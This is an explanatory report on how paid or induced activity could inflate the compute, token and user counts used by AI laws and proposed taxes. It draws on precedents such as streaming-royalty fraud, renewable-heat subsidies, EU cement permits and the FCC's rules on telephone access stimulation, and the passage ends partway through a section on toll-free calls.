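# Inflating compute, token and user thresholds in AI regulation with paid volume

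## What AI thresholds and usage charges count

Several laws on artificial intelligence apply only above a numerical threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers take on extra duties for general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. Online platforms in the EU face stricter rules once they reach 45 million monthly users. Members of the US Congress have also proposed taxing AI companies based on how much text and other data their models process.

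Someone with a stake in the number an AI rule counts might try to raise it by paying other people to generate activity. The most common worry is the opposite, that a company will keep its number artificially low to stay out of a law's reach. Paid inflation has happened outside AI, with telephone minutes and therapy visits among other things. Whether it could happen with AI depends first on what each rule counts.

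### Compute, training, inference and tokens

Compute is the amount of calculation that computer chips do. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point, such as 3.2 times 1.5. FLOP/s stands for operations per second and measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of state and foreign AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly defines FLOPs as operations per second in a passage about training thresholds, which are set in total operations.

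The difference matters because a slow cluster of chips that runs long enough crosses the same threshold as a fast one. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. Ten thousand of them working together would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 in a little under twelve days and the American threshold of 10^26 in just under four months.

Training produces a model. Software feeds the model a stretch of text such as "the capital of France is", compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual word slightly more likely. The software repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to write a soup recipe, and does not change the parameters.

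Models process and produce text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. "Unbelievable", for example, might be split into three tokens, "un", "believ" and "able". Software can split images and sound in a similar way, and according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the main token-tax bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. Providers bill by the token. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a 2,000-token conversation would cost one cent.

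As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token processed. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than the EU's threshold. The one-cent conversation needs about 4 × 10^14, so about 22 billion such conversations would use as much compute as the training did. A service with 300 million users would reach that total after about 75 conversations per user. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that, for widely used systems, cumulative inference uses up to several orders of magnitude more compute than training.

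### Thresholds and usage-based charges

A threshold is a number above which a legal duty, status or benefit begins, so most changes in the count have no legal effect. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform that grows from 10 million to 20 million users stays below the threshold, but one that grows from 44.9 million to 45.1 million faces a new set of obligations.

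A usage-based charge is a tax, fee or regulated payment that rises with each unit of use. Each additional unit costs the payer money and, if the payment goes to a private party, earns that party money. Buying volume therefore affects a charge roughly in proportion to the amount bought. Its effect on a threshold depends on how close the count already is, so a small purchase can have a large effect near the threshold, while even a large purchase may have none far from it.

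Some instruments combine a threshold with a usage charge. Leddy describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would tax data centres' electricity use at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, but only at sites with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. A site drawing a steady 2 megawatts would use about 17.5 million kilowatt-hours a year and owe about $175,000. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed use.

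### The main instruments

Regulators can't directly measure how dangerous an AI model is, so they use training compute as a proxy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that this is practical because compute tracks performance reasonably well, developers can estimate it before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. Very large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold excludes universities and small companies. The article recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, since compute is a poor indicator of how harmful a particular model is.

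The first working compute threshold was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey dated September 2026, lists this threshold as in force at the same level. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models directly.

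The American state laws classify developers in two steps. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy non-profit, confirms that revenue matters only at the second step. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, but the governor had not yet signed it when the Forum wrote. In July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed SB 315 among state "statutes". This suggests the governor had signed it by then, though a congressional summary is weak evidence of that.

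Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It keeps the states' 10^26 threshold but sorts the bigger developers by revenue and AI spending together, measured over 36 months and including affiliates (companies under common control). Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that an earlier discussion draft from the same two members had used the $500 million revenue test. Under the July text, a new Commerce Department official could raise but not lower any of these figures by regulation.

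Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The figures below therefore come from the July version, and the revision may change them. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count the revised bill among three serious frontier AI proposals before Congress in early December, none of which is law.

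The token tax is also a proposal. Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), on 6 August, and the House referred it to two committees. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes a tax that companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, gives starting rates of about 2% for tokens and 3% for transactions, which would rise with unemployment.

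| Instrument | What it counts | Level | Who reports the number | What follows | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training compute of a general-purpose model | More than 10^25 FLOP | The developer, to the European Commission | Presumption of systemic risk, with added duties to assess and reduce it | Law |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Training compute; annual revenue for the upper tier | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million | The developer | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers | Law |
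| Illinois SB 315 | Same as above | Same as above | The developer | Similar duties, plus outside audits of large developers | Passed by the legislature; apparently signed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Training compute; revenue and AI spending over 36 months for the upper tiers | More than 10^26 operations. Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | The developer; large ones register with the Commerce Department | Transparency reports, then a published framework and yearly audits, then continuing independent assessment | Proposal |
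| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly active recipients in the EU | 45 million | The platform or search engine, every six months | Designation by the Commission, then yearly risk assessments and audits | Law |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) | Value of tokens, or AI revenue | A charge on volume or revenue, at about 2% or 3% to start | The company, as taxpayer | Tax due on the higher calculation | Proposal |

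An "active recipient" in the fifth row is a person who used the service at least once in the period. In every row, the number first comes from the company it applies to. Regulators can check it or, under the EU laws, act on other information, but they don't do the counting themselves.

Legislators have also tried other counts. A Utah bill that failed in the state senate in 2026 combined the 10^26 and $500 million tests with a user test. Large developers would have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had 1 million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, pending in the US House, would measure training by its cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists its two tests: a training run whose computing would cost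 over $100 million at US cloud prices, and, for an operator that offers the system to others, at least $500 million earned from that system in the previous year. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed tax, payable in company shares, would start at $200 million of receipts from AI businesses. It would also set a compute threshold for the models it covers, and the Commerce secretary would reset that threshold every year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

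### No compute rule counts customers' use

Ansari compared the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI, and found that all three tie their obligations to training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act, which the survey leaves out, also define a frontier model by its training compute, with a threshold of more than 10^26 operations. To the original training run, the FRONTIER Act adds only later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. Some duties do concern the use of a model that has crossed the threshold (large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their own internal use, for instance), but the amount of use doesn't trigger any duties.

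Ansari regards this as a gap in the rules, since a developer can get better results from a model by using more compute on each answer. A capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length, and the second model would fall below every training-compute threshold in the table.

The same gap is an obstacle for anyone trying to push a count up. If someone paid a crowd to hold billions of conversations with a chatbot, the chips would perform a vast number of operations, but the conversations themselves would add nothing to the model's training total. However, the EU's total includes synthetic data generation, the use of a model to write training material. This is inference in the technical sense, but it counts because the developer uses the output for training.

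### Who would want a high number

Most of these thresholds bring burdens, so companies usually want to stay below them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit, and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The literature on gaming compute thresholds is likewise about staying under them. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, list four techniques for building a highly capable model without crossing the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using large amounts of compute for inference.

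The token tax has prompted a similar concern. Casar (2026) argued in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* that the tax should measure computing power alongside tokens "to avoid companies gaming token counts". He presumably meant undercounting, since the companies would pay the tax.

Others may want a high count, such as a rival who would like a competitor to carry the burden, or a business that receives part of a per-unit payment. Telephone regulation has a long history of the second case. Casar's precedent for a tax rate that moves with need is the Universal Service Fund. American telephone companies pay into it at a rate that regulators adjust every quarter, and other telephone companies collect from it.

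## How paid volume raises a count, and when it pays

A business paid for each unit of activity may be able to profit by buying more activity. Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, did this with streaming royalties. He acquired hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, uploaded them to services such as Spotify, and used automated accounts to play them billions of times. Prosecutors put his takings at more than $10 million in the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). In March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*.

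### Who counts, who pays and who loses

Smith's scheme had five parts that most other schemes share. The counted unit was one play of a song. The streaming services recorded the plays and sent the data to the organisations that divide up royalties. Smith paid for the extra plays. His suppliers were the people he hired to register accounts and the cloud companies whose computers ran them. Other musicians lost money, because the services generally set aside a percentage of their revenue for royalties, which is divided according to each song's share of total plays.

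The services therefore had little of their own money at stake, although they prohibited fake plays and tried to catch them. A recorder can also have a financial reason to miss fakes. *Click Fraud* (Wilbur and Zhu, 2009) models a search engine that has to detect false clicks on adverts but earns money from every one it misses. If advertisers know that 20% of clicks are fake, they bid 20% less and the search engine earns what it would have earned without the fraud. If they're unsure of the share, the search engine's revenue can rise or fall, and under some conditions it does better by letting some fraud through.

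AI companies mostly report their own counts, and outsiders may have no good way to check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds, including the EU's, and found no independent technical way to verify the reported figures.

### Invented, induced, relabelled and genuine volume

Suppose a public health plan pays a chatbot company 5 cents for every medical question it answers for a patient. The company could invent volume by logging a million questions that nobody asked. It could induce volume by paying people to ask questions whose answers they don't need. Induced volume is activity that happened, but only because someone paid for it. Contracted volume, which a third party is paid to generate or bring in, is usually induced. The company could also relabel real volume by billing a patient's request for a soup recipe as a medical question. Questions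 that patients would have asked anyway are genuine volume.

An auditor can show that a log entry is false by finding no patient behind it, but induced volume is harder to deal with because its records can be accurate. In 2012 Northern Ireland began paying businesses for each unit of heat they produced from renewable sources, such as wood-burning boilers. The Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Northern Ireland Non-Domestic Renewable Heat Incentive Scheme* explains that for many boilers the payment was higher than the cost of the fuel, so owners could make money by producing heat they had no use for. A correct meter reading would have shown nothing wrong, because the heat was real.

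Whether volume is induced or invented can depend on how the unit is defined. Smith's songs did play, so if every play counts, his volume was induced. But US royalty regulations exclude manipulated plays, and one distributor's terms required plays to reflect real listening by real consumers. If the unit is a play that somebody chose to hear, Smith invented nearly all of his. For the same reason, a rule that pays for "questions answered" lets more bought volume count than one that pays for questions from patients who needed an answer, though the second is much harder to check.

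### When a payment per unit is worth chasing

For a payment per unit, the scheme earns

V × (r − s − k)

where V is the number of extra units, r is the regulated payment for each, s is the share of it that goes to whoever supplies the volume, and k is the cost of handling each unit.

In the made-up health plan, r is 5 cents. Say the company pays 2 cents per question to an app that steers people towards asking medical questions, and spends 1 cent on computing. Each extra question then earns it 2 cents, and 10 million of them earn $200,000. If the plan cuts its payment to 3 cents, the margin is zero and no volume produces a profit. At 2.5 cents, each question loses half a cent, so 10 million lose $50,000 and more volume increases the loss.

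The supplier has to profit too. An app that spends 2.5 cents to bring in each question won't supply it for 2 cents. So a deal is possible only when the regulated payment exceeds the supplier's cost plus the handling cost, and the two sides can bargain over the difference.

Smith's emails give rough values for a real case. In October 2017 he had 1,040 automated accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day. At his estimate of half a cent per play, that came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. The actual payment seems to have been lower. In 2024 he boasted of 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which is 0.3 cents a play. In 2019 two partners were each getting 10%. If they got that share throughout, s was about 0.06 cents a play. He also put $1.3 million into debit cards for the accounts, or about 0.03 cents a play. That leaves roughly 0.2 cents a play, or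 about $8 million in all, before labour and cloud computing.

The formula leaves out punishment. Smith agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, which on these rough figures is about everything he had made, and the charge carries up to five years in prison.

Northern Ireland's boiler owners could profit without misreporting how much heat they produced. According to ITV's *RHI* (2020), owners of the most common type received 5.9p per kilowatt-hour in 2012, and fuel cost 4.39p. They shared the payment with nobody, so s was zero and the margin was 1.51p. The margin had risen to 2.01p by 2015. Even at the 2012 margin, a 99-kilowatt boiler running day and night for a year would have made about £13,100, whether or not anyone needed the heat.

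Some gap between payment and fuel cost was deliberate, since the payments also had to cover the price of the boiler. But an owner who already has a boiler can ignore its price when deciding whether to burn another bag of pellets, so k includes only the cost of fuel. The mistake was to pay the full rate on every unit of heat, without limit. The government later cut the rate sharply and stopped paying for heat beyond the equivalent of 1,314 hours a year at full output. The heat eligible for payment fell by 36% between the first quarter of 2017 and the first quarter of 2021. Some owners may have switched to other fuels for heat they needed, so the fall isn't a precise measure of the waste.

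### When it pays to cross a threshold

With a threshold, the extra units earn nothing until the count reaches the line. Crossing pays if

B > (T − V0) × c + expected penalty

Here B is the benefit of crossing the threshold T, V0 is the genuine count, and c is the cost of one more counted unit. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss.

Suppose the health plan replaces its payment per question with $250,000 for any company that answers 100 million questions in a year. An induced question still costs 3 cents (2 for the app and 1 for computing), and a 10% chance of a $500,000 fine adds an expected penalty of $50,000. A company with 95 million genuine questions needs 5 million more, which cost $150,000. With the expected penalty, the total is $200,000, so the company gains $50,000. A company with 90 million would have to spend $300,000 on questions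 alone, so it's better off not inducing any. A company breaks even if it has about 93.3 million genuine questions.

Cement makers in the EU faced this choice in real life. The EU gives their plants free permits to emit carbon dioxide. From 2013, a plant whose output had fallen below half its historical level lost half of its free permits for the following year, with deeper cuts below 25% and 10%. *EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a plant that used to make 1 million tonnes of clinker (the main ingredient of cement) and now has customers for only 400,000. Making another 100,000 tonnes brings the plant up to the 50% threshold and secures permits worth €3.25 million. It needs €0.72 million of permits to cover the extra emissions, which leaves €2.53 million.

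That is about €25 for each extra tonne, so the company gains if it can get rid of the clinker at a smaller loss per tonne. At the road transport cost the researchers cite, €25 would cover trucking a tonne nearly 300 kilometres.

Industry executives confirmed in interviews that companies did this when local demand was weak. They exported clinker at a discount, or mixed more of it into their cement in place of cheaper materials. They also moved production from a busy plant to one just below the threshold, which is close to relabelling because the company's total output need not change. In the journal version of the study, Branger, Ponssard and colleagues estimate that the thresholds caused 6.4 million tonnes of excess clinker production in 2012, about 5% of EU output. The estimate depends on a model of what the plants would have made otherwise, in a year when demand was collapsing. The thresholds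 reduced the number of free permits by 4%, but the researchers calculate that tying permits to output would have reduced it by 32%.

### Why effort gathers near the line

Economists call a threshold like this a notch. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes notches from kinks. An ordinary tax bracket creates a kink because the higher rate applies only to income above the line, so earning one dollar over the line costs a few extra cents. At a notch, the whole outcome jumps. Shaviro (2010) gives the example of a 10% tax on the entire income of anyone who earns $100,000 or more, under which going from $99,999.99 to $100,000 adds $10,000 in tax.

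Under Shaviro's tax, someone would need to earn more than $111,111 to take home as much as a person earning just under $100,000. People who can choose their income will avoid the range in between, so incomes should cluster just below $100,000, with a gap above. When crossing the line brings a reward, the pattern reverses. In the made-up health plan, companies with between 93.3 million and 100 million genuine questions would buy enough to reach 100 million, leaving a gap just below it. Companies further down would buy none. A regulator looking for bought volume can therefore start with the counts that only just qualify.

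Most AI thresholds bring burdens, so developers can be expected to stay just below them, as taxpayers do in Shaviro's example. Anyone who deliberately raises a count must have a motive other than avoiding those burdens.

### Motives other than a payment

Some people inflate a count to keep a status. Airlines in the EU normally have to use 80% of their take-off and landing slots at busy airports or lose them for the next season. The EU suspended the rule in March 2020, partly to stop airlines flying empty planes to keep their slots (Soone, 2022). A relaxed version was in force in the winter of 2021–22, when Lufthansa said it would have to fly the equivalent of 18,000 empty planes, according to Which?'s *What are ghost flights and why are they so controversial*. The rule did give airlines a reason to fly empty planes, but Lufthansa stood to gain from a looser one, so its figure may be too high.

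Another motive is to burden a rival. A business can click on a competitor's search adverts until the competitor's advertising budget runs out, which is the second kind of click fraud that Wilbur and Zhu describe. The business receives no payment for the clicks, so its benefit B is the value it places on harming the competitor, and B has to exceed the cost of the clicks.

People also inflate counts to meet a target in a contract or at work. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by the tokens they used, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Some employees responded by running pointless tasks. One employee told a reporter that they had inflated their usage after managers said they weren't using AI enough, according to 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees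 cheated*.

Running up a high token count takes very little effort. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a similar leaderboard at Meta recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million for each of about 85,000 workers. Start-up founder Ege Erdil estimates in The Indian Express' *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening* that a single AI agent running continuously can use that many in a week. At the hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, that week would cost $3,500, but c is close to zero for the employee because the employer pays.

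Employers could also stop it. Amazon closed its leaderboard in May 2026, and Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that the company has since warned its engineers against judging productivity by token use. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) reports that the fad was fading across the industry by July as companies received the bills. While it lasted, it increased revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI, which sold the tokens.

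### Why a tax usually defeats the scheme

A tax makes the regulated payment a cost, so a company that owes t on each unit loses V × (t + s + k) by buying V extra units. Under the proposed federal token tax, which would start at about 2%, a company that secretly paid people to buy $1 million of its own tokens would get the $1 million back as sales, but it would owe about $20,000 more in tax and have to pay the people for their trouble. It might still do this to impress investors or reach a sales target, but the tax gives it no reason to.

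Buying a rival's tokens to raise its tax bill doesn't work well either. To add $20,000 to the bill, an attacker would have to buy $1 million of tokens, and the rival would keep that money, less the cost of running the model.

Inflating a count costs the buyer less if somebody else pays for the tokens. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a criminal who used stolen access keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. Under a token tax, the seller might owe tax on that usage, and the thief would pay for neither the tokens nor the tax. But this thief was supplying a service that resells AI access. A rival who did the same to raise a competitor's taxes would be committing a serious crime for a gain of about 2% of the bill.

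A usage charge becomes worth inflating when one company must pay it to another. The company that collects the charge earns more as usage rises, and it can share that revenue with whoever brings in the extra usage. Some local telephone companies in the United States did this with the per-minute charges they collected from long-distance carriers.

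## Telephone access charges: the fullest precedent

When someone in Chicago phones a cousin in rural Iowa, a long-distance carrier carries the call most of the way, then passes it to the local company that runs the cousin's line. Until the 1970s, most Americans got both services from AT&T's Bell System. A court ordered its breakup in 1982, and the next year the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, set up a uniform system of access charges. The long-distance carrier paid the local company for each minute a call used its network. Local companies published their rates, and long-distance carriers had to pay them.

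A local company could therefore earn more by receiving more calls, and some began paying other businesses to bring calls in. The FCC calls this access stimulation. It wrote rules against the practice in 2011 and extended them in 2019 and 2023 because companies kept finding arrangements the rules didn't cover.

### Why a rural minute was worth so much

A rural telephone company has fewer customers to share the cost of its wires, so it could charge long-distance carriers more per minute than a city company could. The FCC's *Updating the Intercarrier Compensation Regime To Eliminate Access Arbitrage* (2023) describes these higher charges as an implicit subsidy for rural networks. Most small rural companies are "rate-of-return" carriers, meaning a regulatory formula sets their prices to cover their costs plus a profit.

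A price set this way depends on how much traffic the company expects. Suppose it has to recover $400,000 a year from access charges and expects 10 million minutes of calls, so it charges 4 cents a minute. If traffic rises to 100 million minutes at the same rate, the company collects $4 million, although its costs have hardly changed. According to the FCC's *Reforming Legacy Rules for an All-IP Future; Accelerating Network Modernization* (2026), the agency concluded in 2011 that the added cost of completing a call was "very nearly zero". Until that year, a company that had arranged such a jump in traffic didn't have to lower its rate.

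"Competitive" carriers, which entered the market to challenge the old local monopolies, had more opportunity to exploit this. According to *Great Lakes Communication Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*, a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, they based their rates on those of the established company in the same area. They mostly used other companies' networks, so they could set up wherever rates were high.

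### One minute and its money

The partner was usually a business that received a lot of calls, such as a free conference-call service, a chat line or an adult entertainment line. It used telephone numbers in a rural area, and people across the country called them.

Verizon expected access stimulators to bill it $66 million to $88 million in 2010 for about 2 billion minutes, according to the FCC order reproduced in South Dakota Network's *Supplemental Filing in Support of Amended Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2011). That is a price of 3.3 to 4.4 cents a minute, averaged over many local companies. South Dakota Network, which carries calls to small local companies in South Dakota, attached the new order to its case against Sprint over unpaid bills.

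Suppose a woman in Chicago with a flat-rate calling plan dials a free conference line in South Dakota. She pays nothing extra, but her long-distance carrier owes the local phone company 4 cents a minute. If the local company passes half of that to the conference service, it keeps 2 cents, nearly all of which is profit, so the deal easily meets the break-even condition for a payment per unit. The conference service covers its equipment and advertising from its 2 cents and doesn't need to charge anyone. Ten people talking for an hour generate 600 minutes and $24 in access charges.

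The long-distance carrier can't pass the 4 cents on to the woman who made the call. Federal law requires it to average its rates across the country, so it can't charge more for calls to places that are expensive to connect to. It recovers the money from all its customers instead, and the people who use the conference line don't see what it costs.

The traffic was far out of proportion to population. Redfield, South Dakota, has about 2,300 people and one telephone exchange. AT&T told the FCC that Redfield was receiving twice as many minutes a month as all of Verizon's facilities in New York City, according to the FCC's *Updating the Intercarrier Compensation Regime To Eliminate Access Arbitrage* (2019). Iowa has less than 1% of the US population, but Sprint said the state accounted for 11% of its long-distance minutes and 48% of its access payments. South Dakota, with 0.27% of the population,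 accounted for another 8% of Sprint's access payments.

Much of this volume was induced but real, since people did hold conferences and use chat lines. HD Tandem, which delivered calls to rural companies, counted 75 million users in one year. The FCC replied that more than 455 million voice subscribers were paying for those users' calls. By Sprint's count, fewer than 0.2% of its subscribers called the numbers in question, but 56% of its access payments went to the companies behind them. That 56% equals the combined shares of Iowa and South Dakota, so Sprint may have counted every payment in those two states as stimulated.

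Some local companies argued that the money helped them build broadband in rural and tribal areas. The FCC answered that how a company uses its revenue doesn't affect whether its rate is fair. It added that if a company can afford to give away part of its access revenue, its rate must be above cost. ZipDX, a conference service that charged its own customers, complained that it had to compete with services funded by other people's phone bills.

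### The 2011 test

The FCC defined access stimulation by two conditions and made companies that met both cut their rates. It chose not to ban the practice because it thought a ban on revenue sharing would prohibit too much legitimate business.

One condition was an agreement to share access revenue. It could be "express, implied, written or oral", as long as it produced a net payment to the partner over its lifetime. Credits, free services, discounts other than ordinary retail ones, and money that the parties called a marketing fee all counted towards that payment.

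The other condition concerned traffic, and a company could meet it in either of two ways:

- in a calendar month, it received at least three interstate minutes for every one its customers sent (a ratio of 3:1), or
- its interstate minutes grew by more than 100% compared with the same month a year before.

The ratio of incoming to outgoing minutes is a useful signal because a town's residents both make and receive calls, while a conference line only receives them. A local company with 6 million minutes coming in each month and 3 million going out would have a ratio of 2:1. If it signed up a conference service that drew another 60 million incoming minutes, the ratio would rise to 22:1.

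A company that met both conditions had to adjust its rate to reflect its traffic. Rate-of-return carriers recalculated their rates using the higher volume, which in the earlier example would cut the rate from 4 cents to 0.4 cents. Competitive carriers had to match the lowest rate among the large established companies in their state.

Long-distance carriers were well placed to enforce this, even though they couldn't see the private contracts. A carrier could file a complaint if its own traffic records showed that a local company had met the ratio or growth test. The local company then had to prove that it didn't meet the definition.

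The cost fell sharply after 2011. For the earlier period, South Dakota Network's copy of the order cites TEOCO's estimate of more than $2.3 billion over five years, or about $460 million a year. Verizon estimated $330 million to $440 million a year. Both ends of that range are exactly five times the bills Verizon expected for itself, so Verizon probably scaled up from its own market share. By 2019, long-distance carriers put the cost at $60 million to $80 million a year, roughly 80% less than Verizon's estimate.

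The FCC relied on these estimates, but they came largely from companies that were paying the charges and wanted stricter rules. The two-part test also doesn't fully explain the fall, because in the same 2011 order the FCC began reducing many access charges to zero. The FCC says the last of those scheduled cuts took effect in 2020.

### What the 2011 test left open

A long-distance call usually passes through a tandem switch, a hub serving several local exchanges, and then along a transport line to the exchange. Each stage can carry its own charge. The charge at the exchange was among those falling to zero, but many tandem and transport charges remained, so access stimulators turned to them.

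The new opportunity was greatest in Iowa and South Dakota. Long-distance carriers there had to send calls for many small exchanges through a regional hub, run by Aureon in Iowa and by South Dakota Network in South Dakota. The hubs had set their rates for the modest traffic of rural exchanges. A rival transport company could win business by charging only slightly less than the hub and still make a large profit. The long-distance carrier had to pay for whichever route the local company chose.

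Companies had also learned to avoid the revenue-sharing condition. If one owner had both a local company and a conference service, the local company could keep all the access revenue while the conference service ran at a loss. A transport company could also collect the charges and pay the conference service directly, so that the local company shared nothing. T-Mobile reported that some local companies had set up shell companies to carry the traffic and collect a fee on it.

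By 2019 the FCC had evidence that at least 21 competitive carriers were engaged in access stimulation in at least 11 states. It knew of no rate-of-return carriers still doing it, which suggests that the earlier rules had worked on companies that couldn't easily move or restructure.

### The 2019 rules

The FCC's main change was to make the access-stimulating company pay the tandem and transport charges on calls to its own exchange, so a company that picked an expensive route would now pay for it. The FCC also ended the requirement to route traffic to access stimulators through the regional hubs.

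To deal with hidden revenue sharing, it kept the 2011 test and added two others that looked only at traffic.

| Who the test covers | Revenue sharing needed? | Traffic condition | Measured over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive and rate-of-return carriers (2011 test) | Yes | At least 3:1, or growth of more than 100% on the same month a year before | One calendar month |
| Competitive carriers (added in 2019) | No | At least 6:1 | One calendar month |
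| Rate-of-return carriers (added in 2019) | No | At least 10:1, and at least 500,000 incoming interstate minutes a month at one exchange | Average of three calendar months |

All the ratios compare incoming with outgoing interstate minutes. Companies must count the minutes that pass through the switch, rather than the minutes on their bills. A competitive carrier that reaches 6:1 keeps the label until it has stayed below that ratio for six months in a row and doesn't meet the 2011 test.

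Several companies wanted the definition to include distance as well. Under one proposal, a company would have counted as an access stimulator only if it billed for more than 10 miles of transport. The FCC pointed out that a company could then avoid the definition by billing for just under 10 miles, even if it received a thousand minutes for every one it sent.

Wide Voice, a competitive carrier, suggested that an access stimulator might bring in extra outgoing calls to keep its ratio down. A company with 60 million incoming minutes, for example, would fall below 6:1 if it had slightly more than 10 million outgoing minutes. The FCC dismissed the concern because it had no evidence of anyone doing this under the 3:1 test. That lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, since companies could already avoid the 3:1 test by disguising their revenue sharing and so had little need to buy outgoing calls.

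### Innocent companies with lopsided traffic

Rural carriers objected that a ratio alone would catch companies that had done nothing wrong. Their trade association, NTCA, explained that many rural customers now made calls on mobile phones or over the internet but still received them on their landlines, so the local company's ratio would rise even if nobody had paid for any calls. A small company's traffic could also swing sharply with the seasons.

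NTCA calculated that a 6:1 test would wrongly label about 4% of the rate-of-return carriers in a national revenue pool. The FCC accepted this and adopted the 10:1 ratio, the minimum volume and the three-month average that NTCA and AT&T had proposed. It also reasoned that rate-of-return carriers serve fixed communities and can't easily move stimulated traffic between exchanges.

Competitive carriers didn't get the same allowance, though they can also have innocent reasons for lopsided traffic. A carrier that wins a customer service call centre as a client will receive far more calls than it sends. The FCC said that such a carrier could present its evidence or ask for a waiver.

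Several competitive carriers and conference-call companies challenged the rules in court and lost. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the 6:1 ratio was arbitrary, but only in the way a speed limit of 60 miles an hour is. It also found the more lenient test for rate-of-return carriers reasonable, because competitive carriers are generally freer to move and to seek out conference services as customers.

The challengers had a stronger argument about procedure. AT&T and NTCA proposed the 10:1 test after the public comment period had closed, too late for opponents to respond. The court called this argument "troubling" but ruled that the FCC had given enough notice by asking whether it should change the "ratios or triggers".

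The challengers also doubted that savings would reach telephone customers rather than the long-distance carriers' shareholders. The FCC had admitted it couldn't precisely measure the effect of its earlier reforms on prices. The judges let the FCC rely on the expectation that lower costs lead to lower prices in a competitive market, so it didn't have to show that phone bills had fallen.

Waivers have been an unreliable remedy. The FCC has granted some, but three requests from 2020 and 2021 were still pending in February 2026, when the FCC proposed dismissing them as outdated. A company wrongly labelled under the ratio could lose a lot of revenue in five years.

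### Toll-free calls and the 2020 price cuts

When someone calls a toll-free number, the business that owns the number pays for the call, and the local company at the caller's end collects an access charge. Someone who wants to inflate that charge therefore needs to place calls instead of attracting them. The tests for access stimulation are little help, because extra outgoing calls lower a company's ratio of incoming to outgoing calls, which makes it look less suspicious.

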